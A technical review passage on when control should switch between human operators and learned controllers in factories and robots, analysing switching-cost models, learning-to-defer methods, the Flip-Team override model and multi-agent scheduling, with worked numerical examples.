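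Switching also depends on the operator's consent. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), software could change who steered a robot without the operator asking it to. Some operators overrode it, mostly because they found it intrusive and did not want to give up control. This led to a "conflict for control", in which the operator and the software undid each other's switches. If there is time, a manufacturer could avoid this by having the software propose a change and the operator accept it.

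### Robots that infer when to help

A robot can also adapt to what a person is doing without taking over their work. *A Cooperative Shared Control Scheme Based on Intention Recognition* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that used a 3D camera to identify which of three types of screw a worker was holding. It then chose the matching tool and held one end of the screw while the worker tightened the other. All ten attempts to assemble a truck part succeeded, compared with two out of ten when the robot and worker each went at their own pace. The average time rose from about 17 to 19 seconds.

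The extra time may explain part of the improvement. Without intention recognition, only the two attempts that gave the worker the most time, 7.8 and 8.2 seconds, succeeded. With it, the worker always had at least 9.5 seconds. A fairer test would have given the worker the same time in both conditions.

In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026), people chose their own next step while the robot picked from the remaining work. Fourteen participants assembled figures from flat pieces. They finished faster, waited less and felt less frustrated than when a screen assigned tasks to both them and the robot. But an experimenter had to tell the system what each person had done, because the automatic tracking was too slow for that many pieces. In a separate demonstration with working recognition, a person put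 a piece in the wrong place and the robot immediately moved it. This is convenient if the robot is right, but a worker who had a reason for the change would need a way to refuse the correction.

*Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to a learned controller. The robot learned when to fetch parts and pass tools during assembly by imitating demonstrations, not from rewards. Its model plans 16 steps at a time. Some training sequences began while the robot was waiting and ended after it had started to move, so the robot sometimes offered a tool before the person was ready. The researchers corrected this by steering the robot towards positions where it had waited in the demonstrations. In two five-minute trials with a motionless partner, the robot acted too early seven times on average without the correction and never with it. With the correction, its reaction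 time rose from 0.29 to 0.40 seconds.

Sixteen people then assembled a radio with two versions of the robot. One carried out 4 steps before planning again, and the other carried out 12 with the correction. The 12-step version was faster and needed fewer resets, but it bumped people's hands an average of 0.5 times per person, compared with 0.06 for the 4-step version. Participants did not complain, and 11 of the 16 preferred the 12-step version. A factory should probably still choose the 4-step version, at least while the robot is close to someone's hands.

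### From one cell to a whole plant

All these systems decide how an arm moves or which part it handles next, within a single cell or laboratory. Blending in particular does not carry over directly to production planning, because software can average two positions but can't split a machine between two jobs in the same way. The nearest equivalent is Huang and colleagues' method for a simulated assembly line, in which outside advice shifts the policy's preferences before it chooses an action.

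The problem of resuming after human control also occurs in scheduling. If a planner runs the schedule by hand for an hour, the learned scheduler then needs data on which jobs are finished, which tools have changed and which orders the planner has promised to a customer. Ma and colleagues could track progress with a few distances because every subtask moved one object to a known place. A promise made by phone can't be tracked this way, so the planner would have to enter it before handing the schedule back.

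## Learning from experience who should act: the two-layer decision model

Engineers wrote nearly all the switching rules described so far by hand, such as the tank level at which a backup takes over or the phase in which a robot resumes work. In *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2020) developed an algorithm that learns from experience who should act in each situation. They tested it on simulated driving, but the mathematics is not specific to cars.

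### Choosing the agent before the action

The model divides each time step into two layers. In the upper layer, a switching policy picks who acts, based on the state of the process and who had control in the previous step. In the lower layer, the chosen agent, a person or a machine, follows its own policy to take an action, and the process moves to a new state. Because the chosen agent makes decisions such as where to set a valve or which job to run, a plant could add the switching policy to its existing controller.

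The cost of an episode of L steps, such as a shift, is the sum over t = 1, …, L of

c_e(sₜ, aₜ) + c_c(dₜ) + c_x(dₜ, dₜ₋₁)

- sₜ is the state at step t, and aₜ is the action taken in it.
- dₜ is the agent in control, and dₜ₋₁ is the agent who had control one step earlier.
- c_e is the cost of the outcome, such as scrap or delay.
- c_c is the cost of using an agent, such as an operator's time.
- c_x is the switching cost, which may differ between the two directions.

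The aim is to find the switching policy π, with dₜ = πₜ(sₜ, dₜ₋₁), that has the lowest expected total cost. If the engineers know how each agent behaves and how the process responds, a computer can find this policy by working backwards from the last step. Let vₜ(s, d) be the lowest expected cost from step t onwards when the process is in state s and agent d has had control until now. Then

vₜ(s, d) = min over d′ of { c_c(d′) + c_x(d′, d) + Σₐ p_d′(a | s) [ c_e(s, a) + Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) vₜ₊₁(s′, d′) ] }

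Here d′ is a candidate agent for the current step, p_d′(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the process then moves to state s′. The two sums average over the possible actions and next states. Nothing is added after the last step, so v at step L + 1 is zero.

### When to call the planner

Suppose a disturbance on a production line costs 10 per step while a learned scheduler has control and 5 while a planner does. Each change of control costs 6, the planner's time adds no cost, and the scheduler takes over again when the disturbance ends. Calling the planner saves 5 per step but costs 12 for the two changes of control. The saving is 10 over two steps and 15 over three, so calling the planner reduces the total cost only if the disturbance lasts at least three steps.

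The recursion gives the same answer, along with the best choice if the planner already has control. Each number is the total cost from now on, assuming the best choices afterwards.

| Steps of disturbance left | Scheduler keeps control | Scheduler hands over to planner | Planner keeps control | Planner hands back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 17 | 11 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 16 | 26 |
| 3 | 30 | 27 | 21 | 36 |

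With two steps left, whoever has control should keep it, so the switching policy must depend on who acted last. Simplex similarly has separate thresholds for leaving and returning, but here the gap follows from the switching cost and nobody has to choose it. The result also depends on the other costs. If the planner's time costs 1 per step, the saving falls to 4 per step, and switching for a three-step disturbance only breaks even.

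The length of a disturbance may be unknown when it starts. Suppose half of disturbances last one step and half last nine. Calling the planner at once saves 13 on average. Waiting one step, and calling only if the disturbance continues, saves 14 because it avoids pointless calls for one-step disturbances. A switching policy can follow this rule only if the state includes how long the disturbance has lasted.

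### Estimating, planning and trying again

At first, nobody knows the probabilities in the recursion. The algorithm, UCRL2-MC, estimates them over many episodes by repeating four steps:

1. It counts how often each agent took each action in each state, and how often each action led to each next state.
2. It puts a confidence range around each set of frequencies. The range narrows with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations halve it.
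3. It solves the recursion with the most favourable probabilities that the ranges allow.
4. It applies the resulting switching policy for one episode and adds the new observations to the counts.

Step 3 is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. For example, suppose a problem has two states and two actions, and a planner chose the better action in 600 of 1,000 observed steps, out of 10,000 steps in total. With a 5% allowance for error, the formula allows the planner's true probabilities to differ from this record by about 0.4, summed over the two actions. The algorithm therefore plans as if the planner chooses the better action almost 80% of the time. The line benefits if the planner is that good, and new observations correct the estimate otherwise.

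These ranges are wide for a factory. A planner who handles three disturbances a week, each ten steps long, would need about eight months to supply 1,000 observations.

### What the guarantee covers

Balazadeh and colleagues prove an upper limit on the algorithm's *regret*, its total extra cost compared with the best switching policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it doubles when there are four times as many steps. The regret is therefore sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps, and the average extra cost per step approaches zero.

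Early mistakes can be frequent or severe even when regret is sublinear. A regret of 1,000 could come from a thousand short delays or from one broken spindle, and good decisions later can't undo that breakage.

The guarantee also gives little indication of how soon the algorithm becomes useful, and the simulations are much better evidence. For the driving simulation, which has about 1,875 states, the guaranteed limit on regret falls below the worst possible regret only after roughly 7 trillion steps, using the constants from the proof and a 5% allowance for error. In the simulation, the algorithm had learned a sensible policy by about episode 3,000, or 30,000 steps.

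### Sharing data between teams

The model treats the agents' behaviour separately from the response of the process, so several teams can pool part of their data. A company with ten identical lines and ten planners could estimate how the lines respond from all the data, and how each planner acts from that planner's data alone. UCRL2, the general-purpose algorithm that Balazadeh and colleagues used for comparison, combines both in a single estimate, which is of little use to another team.

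The separation does not improve the theoretical guarantee for a single team. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the two-layer method's regret bound in the driving simulation is about 26% higher than UCRL2's for one team and 57% lower for ten. Production lines may also differ more in practice than in their drawings. If one line has a worn spindle, estimates pooled across lines will be wrong for that line.

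In the driving simulation, a car moves for ten steps along three lanes divided into cells. The penalty for entering a cell is 0 on clear road, 2 on grass, 4 on a stone and 10 if another car is there. The machine driver had trained on roads without other cars. The simulated human was a formula that estimates the penalty for each of the three cells ahead, with a random error, and steers towards the lowest. The machine therefore drove better on empty roads, while the simulated human drove better in traffic.

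With one team and 20,000 episodes, UCRL2-MC and UCRL2 had similar regret, which grew more slowly than the number of steps, while the regret of either driver alone grew in proportion to the number of steps. In later episodes, the switching policy gave the simulated human control in heavier traffic, and did so more often when human control and switching carried no penalty. With ten teams, whose simulated humans made errors of different sizes, UCRL2-MC had significantly lower regret than UCRL2 over 5,000 episodes. It also did better with 100 teams in RiverSwim, a standard test problem.

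The highest switching cost in the driving tests was 0.1, a hundredth of the cost of a collision. In the disturbance example, by contrast, the cost of one switch is greater than the planner's cost reduction in a step. The tests therefore show that the algorithm can learn who performs better in which situation, but not how well it learns when switching costs are high. They also involved no real people, whose behaviour is harder to estimate than a fixed formula.

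### People whose behaviour changes

The basic model assumes that an agent's behaviour in a given state stays the same. But a planner who has just taken over may act differently from one who has followed the line all morning. Balazadeh and colleagues can allow for this by estimating behaviour separately according to who had control one step earlier. This covers only the first step after a handover, and it leaves fewer observations for each estimate.

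In *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) trained the machine and the switching rule together in two stages. The first stage used records of people working alone. In the second, the person and the machine shared the task, so training could account for how switching affects the person. The method outperformed several alternatives, again in simulated driving. A factory could begin in the same way with its existing records, but its first switching rule would probably misjudge how people act after an interruption.

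Fatigue changes behaviour over hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's method uses an expert's recent record to decide whether to give them the next case. In tests with simulated experts, it outperformed a method that ignored time. Some of these experts had accuracy curves based on those of real people labelling images.

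That method can update an expert's record only when it hands that expert a case. If a planner does badly before lunch and the system stops sending them cases, their record stays bad even if they are well rested afterwards. Occasionally sending the planner easy cases would keep the record current.

A planner who covers several lines may be busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the cost of calling an expert depend on how much work is already waiting. In the disturbance example, a two-step wait would add 10 to the cost, because the planner would miss two steps that would each have saved 5. The fixed cost of 6 for a change would then be far too low.

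### Information outside the state

The algorithm also needs a state that contains everything relevant to the decision. In the milling example, if the state leaves out the repair time, the algorithm learns a single rule for five-minute and five-hour repairs. Adding the expected repair time to the state might correct this.

Adding fields is also difficult because UCRL2-MC keeps a separate count for every state. Kröger and colleagues described the state of their paint shop with 121 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2¹²¹ states (about 3 × 10³⁶), and most would never occur twice. Balazadeh and colleagues leave methods for continuous states to future work. Until then, a plant would have to reduce the state to a few categories, such as the type of disturbance, its duration so far and the length of the queue.

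### Exploring on real equipment

Optimism is risky on real equipment. If the scheduler has never handled a coolant leak, the algorithm plans as if the scheduler might handle leaks very well, and may give it control during one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the general problem with two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent with no other information cannot tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Most regret guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, for instance because each episode starts afresh, but in a factory, starting a new shift does not undo damage to a spindle.

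Their solution is for the agent to ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar states. The mentor demonstrates an action, and the agent applies it in similar states later. Both the regret relative to the mentor and the number of requests grow more slowly than the number of steps. The method requires that similar states call for similar actions, and learning can be slow. If n numbers describe the state, the limit on regret grows with the number of steps to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the limit on average regret takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 million times as many when n is 10.

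Help from a mentor isn't always enough either. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an algorithm either asks for help constantly or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. It can avoid both only if the mentor's behaviour is regular enough to learn. Factories would be wise to combine such requests with the action filters and interlocks described earlier, which don't depend on the agent recognising an unfamiliar state.

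A system can also learn who should act from records alone. This is common in *learning to defer*, which began with programs that pass a case to an expert when the expert is more likely to be right. In a continuing process, each decision also affects later ones. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) therefore compares calling the expert now with letting the machine act once more and deciding again at the next step. The method draws many plausible models of the process from recorded data. It calls the expert if calling now is better in a large enough share of these models, after subtracting a penalty for the call.

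For the disturbances that last either one step or nine, this comparison would favour waiting one step. The method needs no experiments on patients or machines, but as in the commercial cooling plants, the records contain little about actions that nobody tried.

### Choosing once per task

A simpler approach is to choose a controller at the start of each task and keep it until the end. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, treat this choice as a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. (A journal had accepted their paper in January 2020, so it is about as old as the two-layer model.) The options are a person steering the robot, a fixed controller and a controller that learns from demonstrations and rewards. The method picks the lowest of these estimated costs:

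- for either automatic controller, (1 − p − ασ) × cost of a failure
- for the person, the cost of a demonstration

Here p is the controller's estimated chance of success from the starting position, σ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and α sets how much the method favours uncertain options. Rigter and colleagues set the cost of a failure at 5 and of a demonstration at 1, and assumed that the person always succeeds. With p = 0.7, σ = 0.15 and α = 1, the estimated cost of letting the robot try is 0.75, so the robot tries the task. If more experience leaves p unchanged but reduces σ to 0.05, that estimate rises to 1.25 and the person takes the task.

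The table shows the results for 1,200 simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushes a block. The figures are averages over 15 runs, except for the first row, which follows from the assumed costs.

| Who does the tasks | Total cost | Tasks done by the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person, always | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| The fixed controller, always | 1,613 | 0 |
| The person for 400 tasks, then the learned controller | 934 | 400 |
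| The bandit method's choice of all three | 746 | 197 |

On an easier navigation task, giving all the demonstrations first did about as well as the bandit method. In another test, a real robot had to drive through a partly closed door 400 times. The total cost was 442 with the bandit method and 517 when the same 142 demonstrations were given at the start, though each method was run only once. At the assumed prices, having a person steer every time would have cost only 400. The learned controller might recover the difference with further use, but a plant with short production runs might never use it for long enough.

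The bandit method needs far less data than UCRL2-MC because it predicts only success or failure, not the steps in between. It could suit a choice made once per batch, but it can't call in a planner during a disturbance or weigh the benefit of doing so against the penalty for handing control back.

### Returning control and counting the whole episode

Recent work focuses more on what happens after a handover. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a benchmark in which an agent must decide when to give control to an expert and when to take it back. The agent trains without the expert and then faces unfamiliar tasks. They compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, evaluating more than 2,600 policies. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained under the test conditions. The benchmark penalizes using the expert's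 help but not each change of control, so a method with a good score might still switch needlessly in a factory.

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) limits switching with a minimum holding time instead of a penalty. Its regret bound also grows with the square root of the number of steps, and increasing the number of candidate controllers from 2 to 16 only doubles it. A longer holding time raises the bound. As with Simplex, a safety fallback would have to be able to interrupt the holding time.

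The way researchers count regret can also hide a bad handover. A scheduler might let queues build up and call the planner just before the line jams. If its regret covers only the steps before the call, the scheduler will seem to have performed well. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) therefore defines "switched regret", which also includes the cost of the expert's work after the handover. The two-layer model likewise adds up costs over the whole episode, regardless of who has control.

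In the two-layer model, the switching policy alone decides who acts. Balazadeh and colleagues do not account for people taking control on their own initiative or for differences in reaction time between people and machines. If a planner can override the scheduler at any moment, the best policy also depends on how likely the planner is to do so. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes this likelihood as the person's override propensity.

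## Calculating when a takeover pays: the Flip-Team model

Even when a planner would do better than a learned scheduler, taking control pulls the planner away from other work and may disturb the line. Flip-Team, a model that Sandeep Banik and Naira Hovakimyan of the University of Illinois published in August 2026, calculates how large the benefit of a takeover must be to make it worthwhile. The model also accounts for cases where a person tries to take control and fails.

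Flip-Team's mathematics comes from *FlipDyn* (Banik and Bopardikar, 2022), which models two opponents who repeatedly spend energy to seize control of the same system. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) replaced the opponents with a person and a machine that share a goal, and Flip-Team is a revised version of that model. Flip-Team's examples are vehicles, but nothing in its basic rule is specific to them.

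### Unequal rights to take control

At every step, either the person or the machine has control. The machine gets control only if the person offers it and the machine accepts.

While the machine has control, the person can try to override it and succeeds with probability p, the override propensity. If the machine requests a handover at the same step, the person is certain to get control. Each attempt by the person to change who has control costs h, even if it fails, and each request or acceptance by the machine costs a.

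In a factory, an override might fail because the software rejects it or because the planner hesitates too long. On an ordinary control loop, where an operator can select manual at any time, p should be close to 1 once the operator has decided to act. p was arguably much lower for the operators at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI and then let it run, although nothing technical prevented them from stopping it.

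### Comparing four costs

Let v_M be the expected future cost if the machine controls the next step, and v_P the expected future cost if the person does. Both include the best choices at later steps, so a computer finds them by working backwards from the end, as in the two-layer model. The saving from human control is

D = v_M − v_P

While the machine has control, the person and the machine can each act or do nothing, which gives four possible costs.

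| Person | Machine | Expected cost | Difference from leaving the machine in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Does nothing | v_M | 0 |
| Does nothing | Requests a handover | v_M + a | a |
| Tries to override | Does nothing | p·v_P + (1 − p)·v_M + h | h − pD |
| Takes over | Requests a handover | v_P + h + a | h + a − D |

A request that nobody answers only adds cost, so the second row is never the best choice. Comparing the other three gives the following rules:

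- An override is better than leaving the machine in control if D > h/p.
- An agreed handover is better than leaving the machine in control if D > h + a.
- An agreed handover is better than an override if D > a/(1 − p).

The last rule compares the machine's cost a with the risk that an override fails, which happens with probability 1 − p and loses the saving D.

Suppose the planner's time and attention cost €30 per takeover and the machine's part in a handover costs €20. In hundreds of euros, h = 0.3 and a = 0.2. If p = 0.7, an override pays once the planner would save 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and an agreed handover becomes the better choice once the saving reaches 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. The machine should keep control if the planner would save less than €43. The planner should override it if the saving is between €43 and €67, and the two should agree on a handover if the saving is larger.

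An override is the best choice for some values of D only if h/p is smaller than a/(1 − p), which means

p > h/(h + a)

In the example, this critical threshold is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The next table compares a planner above the threshold with one below it. Negative numbers are savings compared with leaving the machine in control.

| D | Override with p = 0.7 | Override with p = 0.3 | Agreed handover |
|---|---|---|---|
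| 0.4 | +0.02 | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| 0.6 | −0.12 | +0.12 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | −0.26 | +0.06 | −0.30 |

With p = 0.3, an override is worthwhile only when D exceeds 1.0, but an agreed handover is worthwhile when D exceeds 0.5. Letting the scheduler request help therefore halves the saving needed to justify bringing in a planner who seldom manages to step in unasked. However, the model assumes that requests always work. If the planner responded to only 80% of them and both costs were incurred either way, a handover would be worthwhile only when D exceeded 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63.

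Once the person has control, only an agreed handover can return it to the machine. The handover is worthwhile if the machine would save more than h + a. With p = 0.7, whoever has control should keep it while D is between −0.5 and 0.43. As in the two-layer model, the switching costs create this range, which prevents rapid switching.

### A missing comparison in the theorem

The theorem behind Flip-Team gives the same rules as the direct comparison when p is above the critical threshold, but not when p is below it. With p = 0.3, an agreed handover should start at D = 0.5, but the theorem's conditions appear to start it at a different value. Their layout allows two readings. If both printed limits apply to leaving the machine in control, the handover starts at a/(1 − p), or about 0.29. If one of them applies only to overrides, the handover starts at h/p, or 1.0. The second reading fits the proof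 and the accompanying cost formulas better.

The rule loses money under either reading. Under the first, the machine hands over control at D = 0.4, at a net loss of 0.1. Under the second, the machine keeps control at D = 0.7, which misses a saving of 0.2.

The cause is visible in Banik and Hovakimyan's 2025 proof. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices that neither side could improve by changing its own choice alone. At p = 0.3 and D = 0.7, there are two. If both sides do nothing, an override alone would add 0.09 to the cost and a request alone would add 0.2, so neither side has a reason to act. If both agree on a handover, neither has a reason to withdraw. The handover has a cost 0.2 lower than doing nothing, but the proof doesn't include a comparison of the two equilibria. Banik and Hovakimyan note that doing nothing may be a "non-admissible" equilibrium, meaning that another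 one is better, but they don't follow this up.

A companion version of the 2026 work, which tests the model on a car, repeats the theorem's conditions but corrects another mistake from 2025, reversed signs in the formulas for linear systems. A plant can easily make the missing comparison by calculating the costs in the table and choosing the lowest. The critical threshold is correct, but it determines only when an override can be the best choice. Below it, human control may still be worthwhile if the machine requests it.

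### Three seconds of simulated flight

Banik and Hovakimyan tested Flip-Team on a simulated drone that had to descend to a target altitude. Both the "human" and the autonomous controller were formulas. The "human" formula corrected errors faster but used more effort. The switching costs were h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, as in the planner example. The override propensity was 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next thirteen and 0.4 for the last eight.

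| Rule | Average total cost | Changes of control per run | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous controller always | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human controller always | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Human controller while the error exceeds 1 | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Over 1,000 runs with random starting positions, Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than that of constant human control and 11% lower than that of constant autonomous control. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which the results in the table don't support. It also reports that the human was in control 59% of the time. These figures may come from an earlier version of the test, and 6% and 11% are the ones to use.

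The results also don't fit the theory completely. When the autonomous controller has control, the paper describes the human as trying to override it throughout the early and middle part of the run. But an override alone is never the best choice when the propensity p is below 0.6, and p is below 0.6 for 17 of the 30 steps, including the first nine, where it is 0.3. The missing comparison could therefore matter. In principle, a corrected rule could only match or lower the cost of 40.5.

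Each run lasts 30 steps of 0.1 seconds, so control switches almost twice in three seconds. No person could take over a process, understand its state and hand it back that quickly. The model has no delay between getting control and using it well, which is much more realistic for two formulas than for a planner and a scheduler.

In the car test, where p was 0.6 and the task was to stay in lane, switching helped even less. Compared with constant autonomous control, Flip-Team lowered a worst-case measure of cost by 18.7%, and constant human control lowered it by 17.6%. Flip-Team's cost was therefore only about 1.2% lower than that of constant human control. Switching control every ten steps did worse than constant human control but better than constant autonomous control.

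### Why switching on error did badly

The rule that called the human whenever the tracking error exceeded 1 had the highest cost of the four, higher even than leaving either controller in charge throughout. This result matters because many simple alarms work in a similar way. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute the high cost to unnecessary changes of control, because the rule leaves out both switching costs and the override propensity. But the rule changed control only about half as often as Flip-Team, so the number of changes can't be the whole explanation.

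The timing of the takeovers is a more plausible explanation. In this test, the switching cost grows with the square of the distance from the target, so it is four times as high at twice the distance. The error rule calls the human when the drone is far away, where this cost is highest. Failed attempts may add to the total. With p = 0.3, a person needs 3.3 attempts on average to take over, and each attempt adds h. If overrides could fail under the error rule as they do in the model, many failed attempts would have added to its total cost.

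The switching cost grows mainly for mathematical convenience. Giving every cost the same form lets a computer calculate the switching rule in advance for a linear system. In practice, a planner's time does not cost four times as much when a queue is twice as long. With a fixed cost per takeover, the error rule might do considerably better. A rule with separate thresholds for taking and returning control would also have been a stronger baseline. Without one, the test can't show how much of Flip-Team's advantage comes from using p and how much from counting the cost of a change.

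Tests with real operators give independent evidence against simple error triggers, although the trigger failed in a different way. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, the software compared a robot's speed towards its goal with the speed an ideal planner would choose. It switched control when the difference, smoothed over time, exceeded 0.07 metres per second. In a small pilot, this rule switched control so often that the researchers abandoned it.

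They then replaced the software's single error limit with graded categories and had it take some context into account. A reversing robot might look as if it was failing, but whoever was steering was probably backing out of trouble, so the software left control where it was. Sixteen people drove a simulated robot with this version and finished in 374 seconds on average. The same people had averaged 419 seconds seven months earlier, when only they could switch control, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a factory, a scheduler that stops a machine to change its tools also looks unproductive for a while, and a trigger based on output alone would call in the planner even though the decision was sensible.

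### Estimating the override propensity

Banik and Hovakimyan propose to estimate p from experience. For each step of a repeated task, the software counts the occasions when the machine had control and did not request a handover. The estimate is the share of those occasions on which the person chose to override. To follow changes during a task, the software can also update the estimate at every step:

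new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × (1 if the person overrode, otherwise 0)

A λ close to 1 makes the estimate change slowly.

However, this estimates how often people attempt an override, whereas the model's p is the probability that an attempted override succeeds. Suppose a scheduler makes 200 decisions in a month without asking for help, and the planner tries to override 10 of them and succeeds with 9. The model's p is 9/10, or 0.9, so an override is worthwhile if it saves more than 0.33. The proposed estimate is 10/200, or 0.05, which would make the planner look unreliable, even though the planner may have had no reason to intervene in the other 190 decisions.

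The running update has the same problem. With λ = 0.9, an estimate of 0.7 falls to 0.63 after one step without an override and to 0.57 after two. This puts it below the threshold of 0.6, even though the planner has only watched the scheduler work correctly.

If the estimate is below the critical threshold, Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the person or making a takeover easier. If it is consistently above, they suggest that the person may be intervening too much and could learn to trust the machine. This advice makes some sense if the estimate measures how often the person overrides the machine, but not if it measures how often those overrides succeed, because a planner whose overrides always work is not intervening too much.

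They also suggest adjusting h and a to move the threshold. Reducing h from 0.3 to 0.1, perhaps with a screen that shows the planner what has happened so far, lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.33 and reduces the cost of every takeover. Raising a from 0.2 to 0.45 lowers the threshold to 0.4, but only by increasing the cost of an agreed handover. A plant should therefore aim for lower switching costs rather than a particular threshold.

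It would be better to log every attempted override and whether it took effect. Times when a planner wanted to intervene but held back would need a separate record, such as a short note at the end of the shift. Estimates should also be separate for each person, because operators in the robot tests differed widely in how often they switched control, and those who switched often in one trial tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.85.

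### What a plant would have to measure

To use the rule, a plant needs to estimate D, h, a and p for the situations in which control might change. A first estimate of h is the planner's time, but h should also include the harm to whatever the planner was doing before. The machine's cost a could include extra tool changes or the time to prepare a summary for the planner. The saving D is the hardest to estimate, because the plant sees the outcome of each disturbance under only one controller. Planners also tend to take over the difficult cases, so a simple comparison of past results would make them look worse than they are.

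Even counting interventions can take a lot of work. In *Modelling short-term manufacturing flexibility by human intervention and its impact on performance*, de Kok describes a glass-bulb factory that made 110 products on four lines. The factory had no learned controller, and a planner changed the production plan when the plant could not meet a customer's order. De Kok went through nine consecutive weekly plans with the planner, looked for changes in what the plant intended to make in a given week, and found 30 replanning actions. The planner had to explain the cause of each change, because one shortage could alter the orders for several products and be counted more than once.

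At that rate, the glass-bulb plant would have needed about 25 weeks to estimate p well enough to compare it with the threshold of 0.6. If the true value is 0.7, it takes about 84 attempts to bring the standard error down to 0.05, which is just enough to tell the two values apart. De Kok likewise found it easier to measure how often planners intervene than the probability that they do so when a shortage threatens.

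To measure the benefit of intervening, he proposes recording both the performance expected under the original plan and the actual performance after the planner's changes. In some companies, the service level calculated from standard inventory models was below 90%, while customers received more than 95%. For a learned scheduler, this would mean comparing the performance forecast for its schedule before an override with the result afterward. A plant should check that forecast in a simulator or, for minor disturbances, by sometimes letting the scheduler's plan run.

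Frequent overrides do not show that overriding improves results. *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners* (2008) compared planners' decisions with the recommendations of a planning system whose model represented the plant adequately. The planners largely ignored the recommendations, especially when the problem was complex. They may have had information that the system lacked, or they may have trusted it too little. In either case, their behaviour depended on the situation, so using a single propensity p for all disturbances would be misleading. Banik and Hovakimyan leave a propensity that varies with the state to future work.

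D may also depend on the recent past. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier errors by software agents helped predict later ones, and built a takeover model around this clustering. If a scheduler's mistakes also cluster, two bad decisions in an hour should raise the estimated saving from a takeover, even if the queues look normal.

The planner and the scheduler must also have the same objective. If the planner cares most about a promised delivery date and the scheduler's reward favours throughput, they will calculate different values of D. Banik and Hovakimyan extended the 2025 model to two different sets of costs, but the method works in general only if both sides still agree on the difference between human and machine control. The planner and scheduler in this example don't, so someone must decide how much a late order costs before the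 calculation can start.

Even with good measurements, the published tests are a weak basis for relying on the rule. They used simulated people, exactly known costs and one machine controller at a time. With several learned schedulers, the saving from taking over one also depends on how the others respond. Banik and Hovakimyan, in *Shared Autonomy*, propose learning the future costs from data when they are unknown, but report only preliminary results. There appear to be no factory tests. A plant could begin by running the calculation in shadow mode, recording when it would have called the planner and comparing those moments with the planner's own interventions.

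## Factory scheduling with many learned agents and human planners

Flip-Team covers one person and one machine controller, but a large factory may divide its scheduling between dozens of learned agents that trained together. When a planner replaces one of them, the others keep acting as if that agent were still in control. This mismatch can harm the schedule more than the planner's better decision improves it.

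### A leader and its followers

*Scalable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Factory-wide Dynamic Scheduling* (Jang, Klabjan and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheduler designed for an Intel factory that packages and tests chips, by a team half of whom work at Intel. The factory processes chips in batches called lots, and each product goes through a fixed sequence of operations. Several machines can usually perform the same operation, and most machines can handle several products. Converting a machine from one product to another takes time, so the factory limits how long each machine may spend on conversions in a shift. The scheduler mainly decides which machines to convert, when, and to which product.

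A single agent would have too many combinations to consider, about 7 × 10⁴⁷ if 159 machines were all free at once and had only two options each. Jang and colleagues therefore give each operation its own agent, called a *follower*. Whenever one of its machines is free, the follower chooses whether to convert it to another product, and to which one. Its inputs describe its own operation: how each machine is set up and when it will be available, how much conversion time the operation has used in the shift, which lots are waiting, and how much demand is overdue or coming up.

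Another agent, the *leader*, coordinates the followers. At the start of each 12-hour shift, it receives the state of every operation and sends each follower a goal consisting of three numbers between 0 and 1. The numbers have no preset meaning. During training, the leader learns which numbers lead to good results, and the followers learn how to respond to them. A goal of (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) might come to mean something like "save conversion time for later", but a planner couldn't work that out by looking at the numbers.

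After each shift, a follower receives a penalty for every lot that is late at its own operation, and the leader receives one for every late finished product. Separate rewards reduce the credit assignment problem, because a follower no longer gets a penalty for a delay at the other end of the factory. But they also allow a follower to do well at its own operation while sending products to the next operation before it can use them, which the leader's goals are supposed to prevent.

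### The rules that correct a follower

A bad conversion can leave a machine without work for hours, and the limit on conversion time may keep the follower from undoing it in the same shift. Jang and colleagues therefore added handwritten rules that can override a follower. When a follower requests a conversion, the rules work as follows:

1. If lots of the requested product are waiting, the machine converts to that product.
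2. If none are waiting, the machine converts to the most urgent product instead, provided that other machines can finish the waiting lots of its current product.
3. If neither is possible, the machine keeps its current setup.

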